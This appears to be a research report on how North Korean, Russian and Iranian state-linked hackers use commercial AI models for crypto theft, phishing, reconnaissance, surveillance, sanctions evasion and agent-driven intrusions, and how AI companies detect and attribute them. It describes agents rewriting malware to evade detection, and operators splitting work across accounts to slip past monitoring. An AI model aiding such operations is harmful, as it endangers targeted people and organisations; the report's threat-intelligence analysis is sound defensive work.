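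Greig also reports that several security firms say North Korea and others are laundering the money with new, automated methods. These methods do not necessarily use AI, since a simple program can split a sum among thousands of wallets and forward it.

### Why experts suspect AI

No public evidence shows that TraderTraitor used AI against Binance. Constantin (2026) writes that AI use "has not been confirmed" and that Bloomberg presented it as the opinion of experts, although the article's headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, states it as fact. Similarly, EconoTimes reports that AI may help the hackers, under a headline saying that it does.

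The experts point first to the quality of the recent attacks. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's latest techniques pointed to extensive use of AI. The experts suspect that AI particularly helped with researching targets and deceiving employees. A model can search public information about a company's staff and contractors for someone with useful access, then help write a message suited to that person.

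TRM Labs had made a similar argument in April, after two large thefts that month. Drift, a derivatives exchange, lost $285 million. The other victim was KelpDAO, a financial service that runs as software on a blockchain, a cryptocurrency's public ledger. TRM wrote that many earlier North Korean thefts had involved "simple private key compromises", in which hackers obtained the secret codes that control a wallet. The new thefts had taken weeks of work to manipulate complicated blockchain systems. TRM thought this change suggested that the hackers had become more precise, perhaps with help from AI.

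TRM's reasoning has a gap, because a complex attack is evidence of AI only if the hackers were unlikely to manage it without AI. North Korean hackers have practised on cryptocurrency companies since about 2017, and a group that has stolen billions has the money to spend weeks on one target. TRM itself mentions another explanation, that the hackers met some of their targets in person. A language model would help little with that, since it takes time, travel and someone who can play the part.

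The group's size is the strongest reason to take the suspicion seriously. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts estimate TraderTraitor has only about a dozen of North Korea's thousands of hackers. For each large theft, the attackers must understand a different company's software and procedures. Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security firm Zscaler, argues that AI reduces the expertise and time such operations need. A group this small could probably study more targets by asking a model about unfamiliar systems than it could without one.

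But if the estimate is right, the same small group stole $1.5 billion from Bybit when AI models were much weaker. The group may also get help from other North Korean units that the estimate leaves out.

TraderTraitor nonetheless very likely used AI in some way in 2026. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that hackers of every kind now use AI "in some capacity" and have benefited from it. Google had also seen UNC4899 using Gemini in 2025. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reports that North Korean groups are expanding their use of AI but have adopted it to varying degrees, so UNC1069's use of AI is a poor guide to TraderTraitor's.

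It's much less clear that AI made the Binance theft possible, or even much easier. The experts' statements could cover a hacker who only asked a chatbot to correct an email, or one whose AI agent mapped an exchange's withdrawal system. Better evidence might come from a saved conversation on a seized computer, or from an AI company that matched one of its accounts to the intrusion.

The experts also have commercial interests. TRM Labs and Chainalysis sell services for tracing stolen cryptocurrency, and Zscaler sells protection against hackers. All three may gain customers if the threat seems new and growing. Binance has a reason to emphasise that this was "a complex attack", since a simple one would make its security look worse. These interests don't mean that they are wrong. The FBI agrees with the tracing companies about who robbed Binance, and the tracing companies' customers would notice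 if they often blamed the wrong group. Outsiders can check the tracing against public records of transfers, but there is no such record for the claims about AI.

### What the Bybit theft required

The Bybit theft is a useful comparison because its main steps are public. Investigators traced it to the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the wallet software Bybit used. From there, the hackers changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so they approved what looked like a routine transfer but sent the money to the hackers.

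AI could have helped with several parts of the Bybit theft. The hackers had to learn that Bybit relied on Safe, find a developer there with the right access and win that person's trust. They also had to write code that worked the first time, because a failed attempt would probably have alerted the company. Models available in early 2025 could do research, write fluent English and help with programming. No public evidence shows that the hackers used them for this theft, and North Korea already had people who could do this work.

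The FBI also blames North Korea for a theft of about $620 million in cryptocurrency in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The country's hackers could evidently carry out very large thefts without a modern chatbot. If AI has changed anything, it has probably made the hackers faster or given them more targets.

In both the Binance and Bybit thefts, the hackers compromised one engineer's computer and worked from there towards the system that moved the money. Binance lost about four times as much, but it is the largest exchange in the world and had more to lose, so the difference doesn't show that the attack took four times the skill.

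The speed at which cryptocurrency transfers become final also helps explain the size of these thefts. Brian Peretti, a former chief technology officer at the U.S. Treasury, told Bloomberg that he didn't know how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank. Banks on both sides of a large payment check it and can stop it, while a cryptocurrency transfer can be final within minutes. Peretti expects AI to help hackers combine several weaknesses to reach well-guarded targets. But if he is right about banks, these hackers would have stolen far less from one, even with the same AI tools.

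Another North Korean campaign, Contagious Interview, infects software developers' computers through fake job offers. It compromised 30,000 devices and stole at least $10.71 million, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). That is about $360 per device, whereas one Binance engineer's laptop helped provide access to $6.3 billion. AI could easily help North Korea send more fake job offers, but North Korea would probably earn more by using AI to find the few people whose computers provide access to an exchange's money.

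### What the sums can show

TRM Labs attributed about 76 percent of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in the first four months of 2026 to North Korean hackers. Chainalysis data put their share for the year at 89 percent by early November, after the Binance theft. The two companies may count hacks differently, so the difference between the figures doesn't reliably show how much North Korea's share grew.

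Neither figure is good evidence about AI. Much of the 76 percent came from Drift and KelpDAO, and the $6.3 billion from Binance must dominate any total for the year. A few thefts from very rich targets can raise the share even if North Korean hackers attempt no more thefts than before and get no better at them. A steady rise in the number of medium-sized thefts would be better evidence, because it would suggest that the hackers could handle more work at once.

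The Binance theft was worth roughly eight times the highest estimate of what North Korea's IT workers earn in a year, and 18 times the lowest. The $3.6 billion that was not frozen is about four and a half times the highest estimate, and roughly equals North Korea's total foreign currency income in 2024, as implied by the monitoring team's figures. The thieves will not keep all of that money, however.

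With sums this large, even a little help from AI could matter a great deal. If AI had raised the hackers' chance of success at Binance by 13 percentage points, it would have been worth about $800 million to them on average, as much as the IT workers earn in a year by the highest estimate. AI companies have much better evidence that the workers use their models every day, but helping a dozen hackers with a few weeks of research could be more valuable and would leave far fewer conversations to find.

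## How do North Korean phishing and espionage groups use AI models?

North Korea's hackers also break into foreign computers to steal secrets, such as weapons designs and diplomatic correspondence. They usually choose a company or an official, learn enough to make a convincing approach, and send a message that gets them a password or access to a computer. Then they explore the network. AI companies have seen users who belong to North Korean groups, or appear to, prepare for most of these steps, but have seen much less of the break-ins themselves.

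North Korean espionage and theft overlap, so the same account may serve both. OpenAI noticed users who researched hacking tools and also asked about cryptocurrency, a mix it considers typical of North Korean groups.

### Choosing a target

Google's clearest espionage case is UNC2970, whose members target the defence industry and pose as corporate recruiters. Morris's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* associates the group with the Lazarus Group and with Diamond Sleet, Microsoft's name for a North Korean cluster. It also connects UNC2970's use of Gemini to Operation Dream Job, a long-running campaign of fake job offers.

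On 12 February 2026, Google reported that UNC2970 had used Gemini to collect public information and profile valuable targets. The group looked up major cybersecurity and defence companies and mapped specific technical jobs and their salaries. Google calls UNC2970 "North Korean government-backed" without qualification. It doesn't explain how it linked the Gemini accounts to the group, but Google also runs an email service and an incident-response firm, so it can compare a suspicious account with much more than the account's Gemini conversations.

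Google disabled UNC2970's accounts. It says the state hackers in its February report triggered Gemini's safety responses, but it doesn't say whether Gemini refused any of UNC2970's requests. Gemini would probably not refuse a question that was only about an engineer's salary.

Google names no victim either. In the same report, it linked two other groups' research to their later activity. One unidentified group asked Gemini about particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. A Chinese group researched people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign. Google describes no similar follow-up by UNC2970, so the profiles may have led to a break-in, a few ignored messages or nothing.

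### Why profiling looks like recruitment

A hacker posing as a recruiter of radar engineers has to find out which firms employ such engineers, what they call the job and how much they pay, because a real engineer would distrust an offer with the wrong job title or an absurd salary. Real recruiters need the same facts. Salespeople, job-seekers, investors and journalists also want to know who runs which department.

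Most of this information is public, and each answer is harmless on its own. The deception begins when the hacker contacts the engineer, probably by email or on a networking site, where the AI company can't see it. Google writes that UNC2970's activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance".

The number of innocent users makes spies harder to detect. Suppose that 100,000 people a month ask a model about jobs and pay at defence companies, and ten of them work for UNC2970. Even if an automated screen caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to look at a hundred recruiters and job-seekers for every spy. Refusing to answer such questions wouldn't help much, since the group could find the same facts a little more slowly through a search engine or job advertisements.

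An AI company therefore needs evidence beyond the question itself to identify a hacker. An account looks suspicious if it compiles salaries at five defence firms, writes a profile for a fake recruiter and then asks for help with malware, though the company could easily overlook the first two steps on their own. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour because many requests fall into a "gray zone" where they could be innocent or abusive.

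Hackers can make the pattern harder to see by dividing the work among accounts. In a case OpenAI published in October 2025, each account seemed to do only one kind of task. This may just reflect how the operators organised their team, but it would make each account look more ordinary than the operation as a whole.

Google's later reporting suggests that other hackers also do this kind of research. In May 2026, Google described attackers who asked models for the hierarchies of finance, internal security and human resources departments, and for the outside firms that large companies deal with, but it did not attribute these requests to North Korea. It also observed that hackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

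### Writing the message

OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025), first published that February, describes ChatGPT users with possible ties to North Korea who asked for help with phishing. They looked for ways to deceive cryptocurrency investors and traders, and drafted emails and notifications meant to make people reveal sensitive information.

OpenAI described the accounts only as "potentially associated" with North Korean groups. Some behaved in ways consistent with Kimsuky, an espionage group known for phishing, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet. Others were potentially related to an actor that an unnamed "credible source" had linked to APT38, an old name for the North Korean hackers who steal from banks. The case for tying those accounts to North Korea therefore depends on two uncertain links, OpenAI's between the accounts and the actor and the source's between the actor and North Korea.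 But OpenAI began investigating after a tip from an industry partner, so at least one other company had its own reason for suspicion.

OpenAI banned the accounts. Its full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), calls them a "small cluster" and says the model either refused their requests or gave answers that offered nothing new. The report doesn't give the number of refusals or name any victims.

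The October 2025 case involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean. They drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, that imitated messages from government bodies or financial companies. They also worked on fake versions of the web pages that check whether a visitor is human.

OpenAI found that the activity overlapped with phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had reported. The language, subjects and working hours also matched what security researchers expect of North Korean hackers. But OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution".

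That caution seems right, because a criminal in Seoul would also write in Korean and keep Korean hours. Some of the activity fitted the time zone one hour behind, which covers China. Many North Korean IT workers live there, but so do many other people. The overlap with Trellix's findings is better evidence, although OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the malware in those attacks. OpenAI had a firmer link for a Chinese group in the same report, because someone had opened a ChatGPT account with an email address they had reportedly also used to send phishing messages. OpenAI mentions nothing comparable for the Korean-language accounts.

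It isn't clear why Korean speakers would want help writing in Korean. One possible reason is that vocabulary and style differ between North and South Korea, and an odd word could expose the sender. Or they may have wanted to write faster.

OpenAI says its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" across the hacking cases in its October report. It doesn't list refusals for the Korean-language accounts, and it says many of their requests could have had a legitimate purpose. It disabled the accounts and shared technical traces with its partners. The campaign that Trellix described targeted diplomatic missions, but OpenAI doesn't show that anyone received a message written with ChatGPT.

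A year later, Microsoft found messages, possibly written by AI, that hackers had prepared for real targets. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises Microsoft's 29 October report. Microsoft attributed more than 100 decoy documents from August and September 2026 to a North Korean group it calls Onyx Sleet. The documents contained details tailored to each target, and the group used them to phish large numbers of South Koreans.

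Microsoft judged it "highly likely" that an AI platform had produced the documents, because their metadata showed that the group had made dozens of them within minutes. The metadata is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI, because an ordinary program can quickly insert names and job titles from a spreadsheet into a template. A language model would be a much more likely explanation if each document made a different argument to its reader.

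Microsoft similarly inferred that Jade Sleet, its name for TraderTraitor, was using generative AI to learn about its targets and to reach more of them. According to IntelFusions, the group's hackers posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week in June 2026. Each company had its own websites, social media profiles and apparent knowledge of its industry, and one claimed to use AI to analyse blockchains. The hackers approached people who worked in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. Microsoft based its inference on the speed and range of this activity.

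A group with billions of dollars could also have hired more people, or prepared the three companies for months and launched them together. AI still seems the more natural explanation, since it is cheap and widely available in 2026. But the June campaign doesn't show which model the hackers used, or whether it was a commercial one.

Microsoft also saw Diamond Sleet, the cluster that Morris associates with UNC2970, creating fake telecommunications companies with invented staff. UNC2970's research using Gemini could have supported this kind of operation, but no public evidence connects the two.

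OpenAI has the conversations, so it knows that someone used ChatGPT, but it can't be sure the person was North Korean. Microsoft is confident that the decoys and fake recruiters were North Korean, but has to infer that AI helped to make them. Google's account of UNC2970 is stronger than either because Google saw the use of Gemini and firmly attributes it to North Korea.

### Researching flaws and building tools

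The people behind the accounts in OpenAI's February 2025 case mostly used its models for work on software. They asked about weaknesses in various applications and for help with programs that guess passwords and control computers remotely. Much of this work involved tools that anyone could already download.

While getting ChatGPT's help to debug some code, one user revealed web addresses where the hackers had stored malicious programs that security companies apparently didn't know about. OpenAI passed the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now reliably detect the programs.

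The Korean-language accounts that OpenAI described in October worked on stealing passwords saved in web browsers and on software for controlling infected computers. Other accounts in the cluster did less suspicious work, such as adapting a browser add-on for Apple's app store. OpenAI found no evidence that the model gave the users abilities that weren't already publicly available.

Hackers can also get into a target's systems by exploiting flaws in its software. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, had earlier seen Emerald Sleet use language models to research publicly reported flaws, including one from 2022 in a Microsoft support tool. Someone could learn the same things by reading security websites, so the models probably helped mainly by saving time.

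By May 2026, the North Korean group APT45 had sent an AI model "thousands of repetitive prompts" to analyse known flaws and check whether publicly available attack code worked, according to Google. Security companies generally treat APT45 as the group Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet. Google attributes the activity to APT45 without hedging, but doesn't name the model, say how often it refused or identify a victim.

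Old software flaws are still useful to hackers because many organisations take weeks or months to install fixes. A group that has tested attacks for hundreds of flaws can check which ones a new target hasn't fixed. Google thinks that APT45 gained a stronger collection of attacks that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". Google's claim goes further than OpenAI's statements about the two 2025 cases, because it implies that AI let the group do something it couldn't otherwise have managed.

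Google's claim is plausible, but it is more about the amount of work than its difficulty. Google doesn't report that APT45 found a new flaw. The same report describes the first case in which Google believes someone used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, and attributes that attack to criminals. Google says that groups from China and North Korea have shown "significant interest" in using AI to find flaws, so North Korea was probably trying to do so.

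Thousands of near-identical requests should be easier to notice than a few questions about salaries. But companies that defend networks also test known flaws in bulk to find out which repairs are urgent, and they increasingly use AI to do it, so such requests don't prove bad intent.

IntelFusions lists further cases from Microsoft's October report that involve tools rather than messages. Since April 2026, Coral Sleet has run a process for hiding malicious code in private software projects, and Microsoft thinks it "highly likely" that the group built the process with an AI development platform. Sapphire Sleet likely used AI in an August attack on software written in the Rust programming language. Its malware was markedly better than the group's earlier tools, though practice could explain that as well as AI could. Microsoft also names Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, among the products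 that have likely helped several North Korean groups write, fix and disguise code.

### Inside the victim's network

AI companies rarely see a North Korean break-in as it happens. In November 2025, Google wrote that North Korean, Iranian and Chinese hackers were misusing Gemini at every stage of their operations, including data theft. Using a model for data theft could involve asking it to write a program that copies files, which is different from letting it choose which files to copy.

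In late October 2026, Microsoft began to see two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, using ARTEX, according to IntelFusions. ARTEX is a free, open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that organisations normally commission to find their own weaknesses. Hackers can also use it against organisations that haven't agreed to a test.

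Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) lists the two groups among six that have misused the framework. Microsoft says they used it to speed up existing activities, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. This is stronger evidence of AI use than a suspiciously fast batch of documents, because ARTEX is itself an AI tool.

Greig's *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reports that hackers allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies, but it does not tie North Korea to those attacks. IntelFusions mentions breaches at South Korean banks that involved ARTEX, also without attributing them to either North Korean group. Because anyone can download ARTEX, its use in an attack is poor evidence of who carried it out.

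A framework like ARTEX also needs a language model to make its decisions. If Onyx Sleet connected it to a commercial model, that model's developer could have seen the requests, perhaps mixed in with those of legitimate testers. No AI company would have seen them if the group ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

North Korean groups adopted ARTEX quickly, and Chinese groups adopted it at about the same time. Microsoft interprets the North Korean adoption as a sign that those groups will take up new AI tools as soon as they appear. That may be true, but a free tool that works will probably attract hackers from many countries, so the spread of ARTEX doesn't show that North Korea is unusually quick.

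*AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers have used AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Analysing stolen files could matter a lot for espionage, because a group that copies a million documents from a foreign ministry may not have enough people who can read them. A model could pick out the few hundred worth translating.

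### From early 2025 to late 2026

The most visible change is that these groups use AI more. In February 2025, OpenAI described a small number of accounts whose users wanted help with particular scripts and emails. In 2026, Google saw APT45 send thousands of prompts, and Microsoft found more than 100 decoys made by Onyx Sleet, which is probably the same group as APT45. UNC1069 also increased its use of AI against cryptocurrency companies over this period.

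Hackers took up AI agents later than other uses of AI, but more quickly. In February 2026, Google wrote that state hackers were showing interest in agents. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described early experiments, which were still limited by unreliable tools and the risk to operations. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that state and criminal hackers were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. By mid-November, Google was describing hackers who deployed frameworks of several agents working together, and two North Korean groups had started using ARTEX.

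IntelFusions reports that Microsoft considers North Korea's overall adoption of AI high but judges that people still direct the country's operations. The purposes of these operations have hardly changed. North Korean hackers were posing as recruiters and phishing South Koreans long before they had language models.

Microsoft rates each group's adoption of AI on a four-stage scale from "emerging" to "operationalized", which means AI is integrated throughout the group's work. Jade Sleet, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet have reached the top stage. Diamond, Onyx, Pearl and Sapphire Sleet are at the third stage, and Emerald Sleet, also known as Kimsuky, is at the second. No North Korean group is still at the first stage.

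The three top-ranked groups all have strong links to making money. Jade Sleet steals cryptocurrency, and Microsoft connects the other two with the IT-worker scheme. This makes sense because the scheme earns a wage from each fake employee, so it benefits directly when AI lets it run more of them, while a spy may need only one person in the right ministry. Sapphire Sleet is an exception, since it also steals money but ranks lower.

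Kimsuky's low rank is more surprising, since it was among the first North Korean groups that AI companies reported. Microsoft has seen only "possible" AI-generated voice and video from it. The group may be slower to adopt AI, or Microsoft may see less of its activity, partly because Kimsuky also runs AI tools on its own machines.

North Korean use of AI almost certainly grew over the same period, since two firmly attributed groups were running AI agents by November 2026. But the number of published cases can't be used to measure the growth, because the kind of evidence changed. The 2025 cases came from AI companies' own logs, while much of the evidence from autumn 2026 comes from Microsoft, which studied documents, malware and fake companies and often had to infer that AI was used. Analysts who expect hackers to use AI will also probably recognise more of it, and may sometimes see it where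 there is none.

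## Do Iran and Russia use the models in the same way?

People who work for Russia and Iran ask AI models for much the same help as North Koreans do with researching targets, writing messages in foreign languages and building software. But their aims differ. The main disclosed cases involve spying, surveillance, propaganda and buying restricted goods, and none shows either government using a model to raise money.

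Most of the detail comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. It gives each group a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

### Russian espionage

GTG-20006 spied mainly on Ukrainian and other European governments, armed forces and diplomats. Anthropic found that the group had planned, scouted for or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group didn't necessarily break into all of them, but it stole email from at least eight organisations, one of them a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government technology authority.

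The group repeatedly sought information about drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the full development software for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. Russia could use such knowledge to copy Ukraine's drones or defeat them.

The group automated much of this work with AI. Its agents set up phishing sites, sent the messages and watched for people who fell for them. They also sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and rewrote the group's malware whenever security products began to detect it. People still chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

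The group also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotel guests. It sent guests' traffic to its own servers, which offered the guests malware disguised as something useful. It was looking for people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone makers.

Microsoft (2026) had described the hotel campaign in July, using evidence from the compromised networks and the malware. It attributes the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion" of the branch's operations.

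Anthropic is more cautious about who was responsible. It calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. It adds that one operator spoke Russian and that the targets fit Russian state espionage. Microsoft has technical evidence, including similarities to an earlier Midnight Blizzard phishing operation. But it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its account isn't fully independent, and some of what it knows about the group's use of AI may have come from them.

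Even so, this is among the best-documented cases of a state using a commercial model, because one company saw the conversations and another saw the damage. Few North Korean cases have both kinds of evidence for a single operation. The least certain part may be which Russian agency was responsible. Microsoft noticed some resemblance to an operation by Forest Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, before it attributed the activity to the SVR's group.

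Anthropic says it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It doesn't say when it cut off the group's access, and Microsoft still described the intrusions as "ongoing" on 31 July.

Google has weaker evidence of a similar kind. In May 2026 it reported that Russia-linked malware used against Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of pointless code, apparently generated with a language model to disguise the harmful parts. Google inferred this from the code itself, which in one program included comments explaining that certain blocks did nothing. A human author would have little reason to write such comments, so the inference is more reliable than most judgements based on style. The evidence doesn't show which model the attackers used.

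### A buyer in Moscow

Sanctions on Russia restrict what it can buy as well as what it can earn. The user in GTG-27006 described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and used Claude to find goods that European rules barred Russian customers from buying.

The shopping list included German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar-cell wafers made for spacecraft, oxygen systems for aircrews, and encryption systems. The manager also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard. Claude helped find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, and drafted enquiries that hid the final customer's identity. Claude and other software also gathered prices and supplier links for about 40 items per tender, work that a clerk would otherwise have done.

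Any one of these requests could have come from an honest trader. The best evidence of intent is a set of briefings that the manager wrote for their director with Claude's help. In them, the manager cited the European controls, acknowledged that direct supply was blocked, and explained how to route the goods through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction".

The evidence about the customers is less complete. For some orders the manager cited contracts with the Russian government or defence industry, and for others Anthropic couldn't confirm a link to either. Anthropic gives no total value and doesn't say which goods arrived. But the manager asked for help changing the recipient of an order they described as already shipped, so some goods probably got at least part of the way. Anthropic banned the account and began watching for attempts to open new ones.

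This case resembles North Korea's IT-worker scheme more than any other Russian case does. In both, someone uses Claude to pass as an ordinary business contact while hiding whom they work for. The North Korean wants money from the foreign company, while the Russian already has money and wants the company's products.

### Iran's targets abroad

GTG-30004 used Claude to build and run a tool that collects public information about people. The group already had a list of targets, and the tool filled in details about hundreds of individuals in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. It also targeted Jewish diaspora organisations. Separately, the group used Claude to disguise a program that steals passwords.

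Anthropic doesn't say what the profiles were for. They could have helped with phishing, recruitment or harassment, or with planning physical attacks. Anthropic calls the group "Iran-nexus", a loose term that implies some connection with Iran but not necessarily government direction. The published evidence is thin and consists mainly of the choice of targets and the use of Persian in some conversations. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all its surveillance cases, including this one, but doesn't report whether anyone used the profiles.

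In February 2026, Google described similar research by APT42, which it calls "Iranian government-backed" without qualification. APT42 used Gemini to look up official email addresses and possible business partners. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. UNC2970, the North Korean group that poses as recruiters, used Gemini in a very similar way. Google disabled APT42's accounts too. No public evidence connects APT42 with GTG-30004.

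The user in GTG-30005 wanted recommendations for targeting US naval forces in the region. They used Anthropic's model to compile handbooks from public sources, such as satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. They also listed American personnel named in the captions of military photographs and gathered published security flaws in equipment used on ships.

Anthropic dates its surveillance cases to between January and July 2026. Iran fought a war with the United States and Israel that year, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the user was working before, during or after it. Public data also can't reliably show a warship's position, since crews can switch off their transponders and a satellite image may be out of date within hours. Anthropic mentions no attack that relied on the handbooks. Anthropic banned the account and passed intelligence to government authorities.

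The same account was used to write software for Iranian state systems, including part of a mass-surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. This work is better evidence of a government connection than the interest in ships, which an amateur could share.

### Surveillance inside Iran

GTG-30006 targeted Iranians. It used free Claude accounts, spread across 16 single-user organisations, to develop spyware, fake login pages and websites that delivered malware only to visitors in Iran. Some of the sites were disguised as tools for getting round internet censorship, and others used an invented Persian news brand. The likely victims were people looking for information that their government blocks.

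The spyware recorded what people typed in the messaging app Telegram, and a related phone app copied their contacts, messages and media. The group also worked on tools for copying whole mailboxes. Anthropic says the group used Claude to build and test the mailbox tools, not to run live operations, and it doesn't name or count any victims. Claude refused most of the openly malicious requests but still helped with much of the software. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with partners.

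Anthropic calls the group Iranian but doesn't tie it to an agency. The bait makes Iran's security services the obvious suspects, but the choice of victims can mislead because others spy on Iranians too. The same report describes an operation that profiled people inside Iran by details such as their arrest history, and links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled opposition group. It attributes another operation to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools.

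The evidence of state involvement is much stronger for GTG-34007. Anthropic has "high confidence" that two linked units behind 16 accounts were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security forces, and it saw signs that senior officials gave them tasks. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed information into a central system whose files recorded a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and included a tab for "action".

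North Korea has less use for such tools at home, because it lets very few of its people use the internet. Iran has to monitor a large online population, and it needs fewer analysts if a model can read Persian posts in bulk.

### State services, contractors and freelancers

The small number of North Koreans online also makes attribution simpler. A North Korean who can reach a foreign chatbot is almost certainly working for the state, though the state may also hire foreigners. Russia and Iran have tens of millions of internet users, so an account's country is much weaker evidence of who is behind it.

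GTG-20006 and GTG-34007 are the cases most likely to involve state security services. The Moscow procurement manager worked for a supplier, which may have had its own commercial reasons to evade the controls. The user who tracked American ships could have been a government employee or a contractor.

Anthropic also describes a Russian team, GTG-27005, that used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones and trained part of the system on footage of fighting in Ukraine. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Its members claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. It concluded that the members were freelancers with ties to a regional university and that the team was not a state entity. Russia's army could still benefit from such work without having ordered it.

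In other cases, the wording doesn't make clear how the group is related to the state. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that UNC5792, a Russia-based group, experimented with AI in bots that search Telegram channels for information "of interest to Russian authorities". The group could be part of a government agency or selling to one.

Russian speakers also use AI to make money, but not evidently for the state. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic treats the group as financially motivated and doesn't link it to the Russian government. If North Korean state hackers had carried out the same theft, the money would have counted as state revenue, so the countries differ partly in who keeps the proceeds.

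### Different aims or different disclosures?

The states' aims probably differ. Russia and Iran have long earned far more from oil than their hackers could plausibly steal, while North Korea depends heavily on theft for foreign currency. Russia is at war with Ukraine and needs military intelligence and parts. Iran's government worries about Israel, the United States and its own citizens.

AI has lowered the cost of watching people but hasn't changed whom governments choose to watch, in the view of Anthropic's threat intelligence head, Jacob Klein. He made the point to Axios, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The Russian and North Korean cases also mostly fit this pattern, since the SVR was spying on diplomats and North Korea was stealing cryptocurrency before either had access to chatbots.

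But the published cases don't reliably show how much each state uses the models for each purpose. OpenAI's reports, for example, give more prominence to Russian propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute used the names of real researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network it described as a content farm. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a likely Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier ban.

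Anthropic also found propaganda, including four accounts that produced material for Russian state media and three tied to Iranian state institutions. But Russia would appear to use the models mainly for spying if we looked only at Anthropic's hacking cases, and mainly for propaganda if we looked only at these OpenAI cases. The difference might come from what Russians use each product for, or from what each company's investigators look for.

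Anthropic's preference for novel cases also affects the comparison, and may explain why its September report includes no North Korean case. The Moscow buyer appears in a section on conventional weapons, which Anthropic presents as a new category of misuse. North Korea also has to buy banned components through intermediaries, and its buyers may use AI in the same way without appearing in any company's report.

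Comparing cases that one company published together is a fairer test. In June 2025, an OpenAI report covered both deceptive employment schemes resembling North Korea's and covert influence attempts potentially linked to Russia and Iran. This supports a real difference in aims, though a handful of cases can't show how large it is. In February 2026, Google described North Korea's UNC2970 and Iran's APT42 together, and both were doing nearly the same thing, researching people to deceive them.

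North Korea's interest in money is also well documented outside the AI companies' reports. Court records show the wages, and public ledgers show the cryptocurrency thefts. The companies' reports describe no thefts by the Russian or Iranian state, but that is weak evidence that neither state has tried one with AI. It is even weaker evidence about espionage by North Korea, whose spies use the same models for much the same work as Iran's.

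## How much does AI add to these operations?

North Korea, Iran and Russia all use commercial AI models, but that alone doesn't show how much the models help them. A hacker who gets Claude to write a script might otherwise have written it an hour later, or might never have managed it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for what someone can do with AI beyond what they could do without it.

### What uplift means

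It is hard to measure how much AI adds to an operation because nobody can observe the same operation without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from a baseline, the risk from hackers who make little or no use of AI, which it estimates from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. It then uses tests of AI models' hacking ability to estimate how much AI would change each part of that baseline. Experts supplied these estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also tried using language models in place of experts. The results are careful judgements, but they depend on how well the experts can guess what hackers would do without AI.

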